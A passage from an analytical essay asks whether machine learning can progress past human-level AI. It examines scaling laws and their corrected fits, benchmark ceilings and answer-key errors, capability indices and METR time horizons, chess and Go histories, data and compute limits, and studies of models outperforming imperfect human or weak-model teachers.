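Faults can also appear during training. While training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, Google researchers saw the error jump suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, they went back to a copy of the network from shortly before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the researchers used them on an earlier copy of the network, so the jumps came from some combination of the data and the state of the weights. The researchers got past the jumps without identifying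 that combination.

Such remedies are often good enough, but they take time and computation, and some faults may have no remedy. A human-level network might have a weakness that kept it below the best people in some field, and that remained however its developers changed the training recipe. They would know only that their changes had not worked. This is the most plausible way opacity could keep machine learning from reaching AI+, but the weakness would have to persist through decades of trials to refute the extension premise.

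### The cost of training again

A better recipe can improve an existing network only if developers can apply it through further training. A new architecture usually means starting again from random weights. The research organisation Forethought examined the resulting delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and leading models came one to two years apart.

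Forethought's analysis concerns a future in which AI systems do all AI research, but its reasoning about delay is useful more generally. Forethought estimates that, ignoring the time needed for retraining, AI software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers would use to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer.

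Forethought's simulation gives a much longer delay from retraining because it starts with long training runs, while the simpler calculation is based on developers having shortened them all along. If the first training run takes 100 days and AI suddenly takes over all the research, runaway growth takes about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. With a first run of 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time. Both results depend on developers being able to shorten training by spreading it over more chips.

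*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that a fixed minimum delay in producing each generation of AI rules out the most extreme forecasts, in which capability grows to infinity by a finite date. This holds however much each generation adds, though capability can still grow extremely fast.

The delay hardly matters for the extension premise, because at one to two years per generation, two decades are enough for 10 to 20 new networks. Money is a more serious constraint, since a laboratory that can afford only one full-sized training run a year can't test many ideas at full size.

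### What interpretability research has contributed

Interpretability research tries to work out what the weights of a trained network do. If it succeeded completely, the objection from opacity would disappear. So far it has contributed little to making networks more capable. Its best-known contribution began when Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next.

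Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this discovery in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve a rival architecture. They tested it on small artificial tasks that required the same kind of copying and recall, then added operations that corrected its failures. The new design predicted ordinary text almost as well as a transformer, and a hybrid that kept two of the transformer's attention layers did slightly better than a full transformer. The researchers knew what to test for because they knew what one mechanism did, but they still had to find out by trial whether the redesigned network worked. Such partial knowledge would be most valuable if it helped researchers predict, from a small network, which changes would improve a large one.

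## Whether scaling curves flatten near human level

Developers don't need a new idea to make a network larger and train it with more data and computing power. If networks keep improving beyond human level when developers do this, machine learning is extendible in a very simple way. Graphs of their performance often flatten, sometimes close to human level, but a limit on what networks can learn is only one of several possible causes.

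### Reading a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, data or computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) They then fitted this formula to the results:

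L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data.
- A and a determine how much error comes from the network's limited size, and how fast it falls as N grows.
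- B and b do the same for the limited amount of data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

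A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 to choosing among about six. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so this improvement, which comes from increasing both N and D tenfold, takes a hundred times the computation. The table continues the series.

| Weights | Tokens | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
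| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.062 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.032 |

The part of the error that a model can still remove halves at every step, and would form almost a straight line on logarithmic axes. On a graph of the loss, these four points look like a curve that is levelling off. That curve alone doesn't show whether progress has stopped or is continuing at the same proportional rate.

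A curve can also flatten because only one input is growing. Before Chinchilla, many developers kept making networks larger but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens. For an infinitely large network trained on that much text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. A plot of loss against size alone would have approached that limit, but more text would have let the loss fall further. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, took about as much computation to train as Chinchilla, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

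The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula with these constants did not fit them. This was partly because the published exponents had been rounded, which alone inflated the error due to limited data by about 13% for a typical data set. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They change the two worked results from 1.94 to 1.97 and from 1.81 to 1.89.

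With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model could not achieve a loss below about 1.82, but the original constants give a slightly lower loss for a model only ten times Chinchilla's size. Two fits to largely the same experiments therefore give different answers about whether such a loss is possible. Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice to increase weights and tokens in equal proportion has held up better. The corrected formula agrees with the roughly 20 tokens per weight that they used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the constant ratio to the two exponents being nearly equal.

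Extrapolating such a formula is riskier than using it to divide a budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions of large training runs from smaller ones get worse as the gap in computation widens. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. So forecasts that the loss will level off at a particular value, or keep falling smoothly through many more hundredfold increases in computation, deserve little confidence.

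### What the irreducible loss measures

E reflects how unpredictable the text is, not human level, the point at which a model predicts text as well as the people who wrote it. Chance limits how well anyone can predict the tosses of a biased coin, and similarly no reader can be sure which name a novelist will give to the next character.

The value of E therefore depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to a different collection of web pages and gets an E of about 1.87. Differences between kinds of text can be much larger. Chinchilla's error was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 0.87 on film subtitles (a byte is about one character of English). Code repeats itself far more than conversation does, so the lower error on code doesn't mean that Chinchilla was better at programming than at writing film dialogue.

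People also have a loss when they predict text, and it is much higher than E. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess each token in random passages of web text before seeing it. The participants averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, got 56% right on the same text. A model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people who each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

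Part of the gap came from the unfamiliar way the software divides words into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and estimated the probability that the left-hand one was real. This gave an indirect estimate of human loss, which was again worse than the loss of small models. This estimate is less reliable, because some players found the scoring confusing and many people are bad at stating probabilities. Together, the experiments make it very likely that language models passed human level at this task while they were still small.

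Those small models were not human-level AI, and they wrote much less coherently than the people they had beaten at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well means assigning a probability to every plausible one. Knowing a huge number of facts, such as how common a rare surname is, also improves prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models can predict better than people and still plan poorly.

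A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning. If a model's probability for the right token rises from 10% to 90% only on those tokens, its average loss falls by (ln 9)/1000, or about 0.002. That change would be hard to see on a graph, although the model now gets nearly all the difficult steps right. Gopher and Chinchilla are a less extreme, real example. By the original formula, their losses differ by only about 0.06, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

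Loss curves are therefore a poor guide to whether AI will hit a ceiling near human level. Models passed the human score long ago without slowing down there, and the level at which loss eventually flattens does not depend on human ability. Tests of particular skills are more relevant, but they can produce plateaus of their own.

### Plateaus that come from the test

On most tests the highest possible score is 100%, so progress must slow as a system approaches it. The blog post *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes this on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits. The best programs had an error rate of 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998. This halved within five years but took much longer to halve again, reaching 0.21% after nearly two decades. The post suggests that deep learning might be close to its limits, which "may easily be human-level". But an error rate of 0.21% means only 21 mistakes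 on the 10,000 test images, some of which are barely legible, and no improvement in vision could have raised the score by more than 0.21 percentage points.

Mistakes in the answer key lower the maximum further. If 6% of the listed answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 94%. An expert who is right 95% of the time scores about 89%, and a system that is right 99% of the time scores about 93%. This system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the expert, but their scores look almost equal.

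Human labels create a stricter limit when the test treats them as the truth. AI Impacts describes such a case in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. Doctors diagnose this eye disease from photographs of the retina, and a diagnosis usually counts as correct if it matches the pooled opinion of several experts. Suppose the panel is right about 95% of the photographs. A program that was always right would score 95%, while one that reproduced the panel's opinions, including its mistakes, would score 100%. A program could therefore show on this test that it was better than one member of the panel, but not that it was better than the panel as a whole.

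Two audits from 2026 show how serious such faults can be. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, and a model solves one if its fix passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, as the technology site The Decoder reported, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them without any gain in skill, so a flat stretch on this benchmark is very weak evidence about programming ability.

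FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Wrong answers in the old version could have held down a model's score and made it seem to have reached the limit of its mathematical ability. According to a September 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Better models will now all get the same score on it, so the graph will be flat whether or not mathematical ability keeps improving.

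### Measures that continue past human level

One way to avoid a maximum score is to combine many tests and keep adding harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the method Ho and colleagues used to put models on a common scale. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability together, so a model that solves harder tests can always score higher. According to the website Globaia, the units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results.

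According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose as follows:

| Model | Date | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The gain was about 9 points a year over the first interval, 12 over the second and 16 over the third. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration in several measures, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

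Checking whether progress changed at human level requires placing people and models on the same scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this for technical and scientific tests. It estimates that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. It forecasts that they will pass top performers in October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. Progress on the index did not slow as models passed the first three groups, though a barrier at human level would be expected to slow it.

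The human data are sparse, however, and a single score can't show differences between skills. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore separates four kinds of ability. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have passed every human group, though according to the post this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On tasks that require acting over many steps, the best models had only just reached the level of skilled generalists by summer 2026. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. If the trend stays linear, models will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model gave a different solution, which moves the dates by months or even years.

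The top of the human range matters most for Chalmers's argument, and the evidence there is still a forecast. If there were a ceiling between the average expert and the best one, results on fluid intelligence and long tasks would not yet clearly show it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure has no maximum score. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR's January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter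 version of the measure.

METR could only establish that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Nobody can tell from this series whether progress continued, sped up or stopped after the spring of 2026. If METR had plotted the lower bound as an ordinary data point, the curve might have seemed to flatten because of the shortage of long tasks.

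Longer tests are becoming available. Epoch AI and METR developed one called MirrorCode, in which models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%, so the test can still measure improvement.

Skilled people can do all of METR's tasks, so a model could reach a horizon of a month without ever doing anything beyond the best human. The horizon is good evidence that models did not stall well below human level, but much weaker evidence about whether they can exceed it.

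### How long systems took to cross the human range

In competitive games, no answer key limits the score, since a better player simply wins more often. Chess players use the Elo rating, which depends on results against rated opponents. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%. Beginners are at about 800, the average player at 1500, and the highest human rating so far recorded in the sources is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from 2014.

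AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to 1957 and puts it at about beginner level. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no program was rated above every human until 2006, about 49 years after the first complete program. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit.

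The history of Go is similar. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a new version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes a game with a ceiling. The program Chinook was about as good as the world champion in 1994, after about 38 years of progress, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Programs kept improving for 13 years after reaching human level, so the ceiling was above it.

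AI Impacts has collected dates for other tasks, including the computer game StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and photograph recognition in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | From beginner to superhuman | Further progress (up to 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | 14 years, no known limit |
| Go | More than 30 years | At least 3 years |
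| English draughts | About 38 years | 13 years, until perfect play |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level | About 2 years |
| ImageNet photographs | 3 years | 5 years, at a slower pace |

Progress slowed visibly after human level only on ImageNet, the only task in the table with a maximum score and human labels. The trained-human benchmark there was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had practised the categories, so models could improve on it by at most 5.1 percentage points. Scores in the games had no such limit and kept rising after human level.

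The list includes only tasks on which machines succeeded, so it can't show how often systems get stuck below human level. But it is evidence against the idea that something about human level itself stops them, because programs passed that level about as fast as they had approached it.

That speed was sometimes very low. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* uses chess as evidence against the view that a machine as clever as an ordinary person would almost immediately become as clever as Einstein. By a slightly different count, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, and at that rate, going from the average player's rating to Carlsen's would take about 37 years. Chalmers allows decades between human-level AI and AI+, so progress this slow might barely satisfy his premise. The capability index suggests a much faster crossing, with about three years between average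 people and experts on technical tests.

### The rising price of improvement

The figure of 37.6 points comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Three-day temperature forecasts in the United States improved by a third of a degree Fahrenheit per tenfold increase. Protein structure predictions improved by 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although that estimate rests on only five systems. In all five fields, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains.

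Thorstad uses these results to argue against the singularity hypothesis. If intelligence grows only linearly while computing power grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow even faster. He asks his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and says none has appeared.

The strength of this argument depends partly on the choice of scale. Elo is logarithmic, and a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning against a fixed opponent by about four. Ten times the computing power therefore gives about four times the odds, which is still less than proportional, as Thorstad claims, but looks much less discouraging than a linear gain. METR's time horizon, which grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could also serve as the measure he asks for. He could fairly reply that a task 200 times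 as long is not 200 times as difficult, and that computing power grew enormously over the same period.

To assess the extension premise, we only need to know how much computing power linear gains require. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, getting from the average chess player to the best human takes about 5.7 tenfold increases, or roughly half a million times as much computing power. Stockfish, the best program of July 2021, was rated 3547, which is 665 points above Carlsen's record. That lead took about another 560-fold increase and gives Stockfish an expected score of 98% against him. The comparison is approximate because programs get their ratings mostly from games against other programs. Progress continued past human level, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again.

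Chess programmers could afford more computing power because computers quickly became cheaper. Thompson and colleagues point out that if prices stop falling, each further tenfold increase in computing power will cost about ten times as much. More computing power could then still improve a method in principle, but its users might find the next improvement too expensive.

The calculation overstates how much computing power a given level requires, because programs improved at the same time as computers. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, but they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later, on far more powerful hardware. Computing power and better algorithms can substitute for each other, and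 once someone has found a better algorithm, everyone can reach the old level with less computing power.

For language models, the equivalent gain from ten times the training computation is about 0.39 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is roughly how much frontier models have recently improved every eight months.

### Limits on data and computing power

Developers cannot follow the table of Chinchilla's successors for long, because there is not enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a network with 10 trillion weights would need about 292 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training computation. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out between 2026 and 2032. The last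 row of the table requires 1,400 trillion tokens, which is above the top of that range.

Developers also use more text per weight than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller network trained on much more text costs less to run, so many developers deliberately train past that point. They can also repeat text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit declines. Four passes would stretch 300 trillion tokens to the equivalent of about 1,200 trillion. Developers can also use images, video, text written by models, or reinforcement learning, which has its own scaling curves.

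A shortage of text could stop this kind of improvement at any level of skill. Stopping at human level would be a coincidence, unless learning from human text also limits a model to what humans can do. We cannot determine whether it does from scaling laws for prediction.

Money and electricity limit the growth of computing power. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, much of it in AI. This was 77% more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed $7 trillion a year by 2030, which is hard to imagine. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest working AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A centre with a hundred times that power would use about a fifth of the electricity the United States now uses. More efficient chips and longer training runs would reduce the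 power needed, but another hundredfold increase in computing power will be much harder than the last one.

Better algorithms could make up for some of this. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, a little over four years of algorithmic progress would be worth a hundredfold increase in computing power. But the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured depended on large networks, so algorithmic progress may also slow once computing budgets stop growing.

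## Whether learning from human examples stops at human skill

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, which is a simple reason to expect progress to stop near human skill. A system that copies its teacher perfectly performs as well as the teacher. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains why pure imitation can't surpass the teacher. Without a reward or some other sign of success, the learner can't tell the teacher's mistakes from good decisions, so it copies both.

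Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the argument for several teachers. Suppose that k experts are equally likely to answer any question, and that expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A learner with unlimited data that minimises its prediction error ends up with the average of the experts:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

If the model draws its answers at random from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. A model trained on three experts who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time is right 60% of the time. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model can't beat the best expert.

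The proof is correct, but it holds only under strict conditions. The learner must match its teachers exactly, including their mistakes, and draw its answers at random. No expert can answer more often on the subjects they know best. For the proof to set a limit at human skill, the examples must also show only the best human skill. Real systems often don't meet these conditions.

### Predicting people is harder than being one of them

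In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting human text is harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply the primes 89 and 97 and write the product, 8,633, followed by the two primes. A reader who sees only the product must factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to factor the product with existing computers. He also argued that predicting exactly which mistake a person will make takes more insight than making it.

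Some text also records events that did not depend on the writer's skill. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports what happened that day. A model that could predict such passages would have learned enough about the world to predict outcomes that the writer may not have been able to. The limit that comes from imitating people doesn't apply to this material, although people still decide what to measure and write down.

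Training on prediction therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being an actual human. One reader replied that this depends on how well the task has to be done, since predicting text almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical person, but predicting it badly is easy. Another reader objected that the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the argument concerns only their training task. Neither objection refutes his main point, but together they show that it implies little about any particular model.

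A model may never learn what the task demands. A language model is unlikely to learn to factor 600-digit numbers just because the answers would lower its loss, and training can find many easier improvements first, such as better guesses about rare surnames. A model may also acquire an ability and not display it. Suppose 70% of the people who write about a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer. The best possible predictor assigns that answer a probability of 70%, even if it could work out the right one, so it will usually write the mistake when it continues a typical discussion of the puzzle. Prediction and performance can differ greatly, as with the small models that beat people at guessing the next token but wrote less coherently than those people.

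### Combining many sources

The easiest condition to drop is that the model draws its answers at random. A setting called temperature controls how a program turns a language model's probabilities into a choice. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, if three chess moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature near 0, the program almost always picks the most probable move.

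If the probabilities reflect the choices of many players, picking the most likely move amounts to holding a vote among them. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose that eleven advisers answer a yes-or-no question and that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11

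Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisers out of eleven. With 101 advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all the advisers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If they share a misconception about a fifth of the questions, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many advisers there are.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in chess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games came from a database of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess server, from January to October 2023. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost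 a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, above every player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. In Stockfish's evaluations of games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves until they blunder, and blunder in different places, so a vote removes many of the blunders.

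The model whose training data was capped at a rating of 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the cap rose, which left less disagreement for a vote to resolve. The experiment does not rule out that a network of this size playing from a written record reaches its own limit at around 1500. A later test suggests that better examples can matter more than voting among weak ones. *CHSM8* (2026) matched a newer chess transformer against the model with the 1500 cap over 200 games, of which the newer model won 163 and lost 7. Its developers expected a large gap because of the cap on the older model's data.

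Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the effect of voting "skill denoising" and add two other ways for a model to beat its sources. They tested all three using short texts that simulated experts wrote about invented people and places. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts still answered over 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were spread over many names, so the right answer was usually still the most common one.

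Skill selection depends on people writing mostly about what they know, and it can work even when non-experts share a misconception. Suppose that a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and that a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text faithfully, without any voting, is right on

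0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

of the questions in both subjects. If each wrote half the text on both subjects, the figure would fall to 70%. In the invented world, models that learned from enough specialists came close to perfect accuracy, although each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Skill generalisation means answering questions that none of the experts could answer. For instance, one expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on separate facts like these, then asked it to combine them. It answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 34% of the combined ones. Guessing based on which names and relations occur together scored 20%. Varying the wording of the training texts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering,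 it got over 60% right.

Skill selection helps explain how a chatbot can competently discuss more subjects than any one person, but within a single subject it can only bring the model up to the level of the best specialist. Denoising can go further, but only by removing accidental mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Combining knowledge from different specialists is more likely to produce something new, but Abreu and colleagues' models did worst at this. Their taxonomy leaves out the discovery of new skills.

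### Students that outperform a weak teacher

A model can also avoid its teacher's mistakes because it learned something better beforehand. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, where they wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model took the place of the people:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
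2. They trained a larger, already pretrained model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find the best score it could achieve.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best score − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible one. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The share rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost no gain from the weakest teachers. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer,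 students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

A student model can lose its advantage over a weak teacher if it trains too much on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited labels, simple training should lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly and gain nothing over it. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through all the labels once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) presents a theoretical result that the student's gain is approximately equal to its remaining disagreement with the teacher. To do better than the teacher, the student therefore has to disagree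 where the teacher is wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the best teacher for a particular student need not be the most accurate one.

Later methods recovered much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and trains the student only on those, which works nearly as well as training on correct answers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

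Even a student that recovers the whole gap does only as well as it would have done if trained on correct answers. Its advantage over the teacher came from pretraining on a great deal of competent human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be better than those for superhuman abilities, which no human text demonstrates. The experiments suggest that flawed human examples could bring out an ability that a model already has and its teachers lack, but they do not show how a model would acquire such an ability.

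### Robots that outperform their demonstrators

A demonstration can fall well short of the demonstrator's skill. Someone guiding a robot arm with a joystick may have to switch between modes that control different directions of movement, so the arm moves slowly and in separate stages. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a real arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The arm took 100 seconds when it simply copied the demonstrations and 12 seconds when trained with their method.

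The method estimates from the demonstrations how close each situation is to the finished task, treating later situations in a demonstration as closer. The robot then practises using any movement it can make and receives a reward whenever it gets closer to the goal. This let it find smooth, direct movements that nobody had shown it. The demonstrations supplied the goal, but the improvement came from the reward and the practice, so the result is consistent with the limit on pure imitation.

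*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes three tasks that skilled operators could hardly demonstrate by remote control, including carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes with two grippers and pouring wine into a glass held in a robotic hand. The operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts on each task. An AI coding agent then wrote rules that restricted risky commands, such as sudden movements of the hand holding the glass, and revised the rules after studying the failures. With these rules, operators succeeded 70 to 90% of the time. Robots that learned from the resulting recordings, including failed attempts, succeeded 60 to 70% of the time with the same rules in force. The robots did far better than unaided operators, but no better overall than operators who had the rules.

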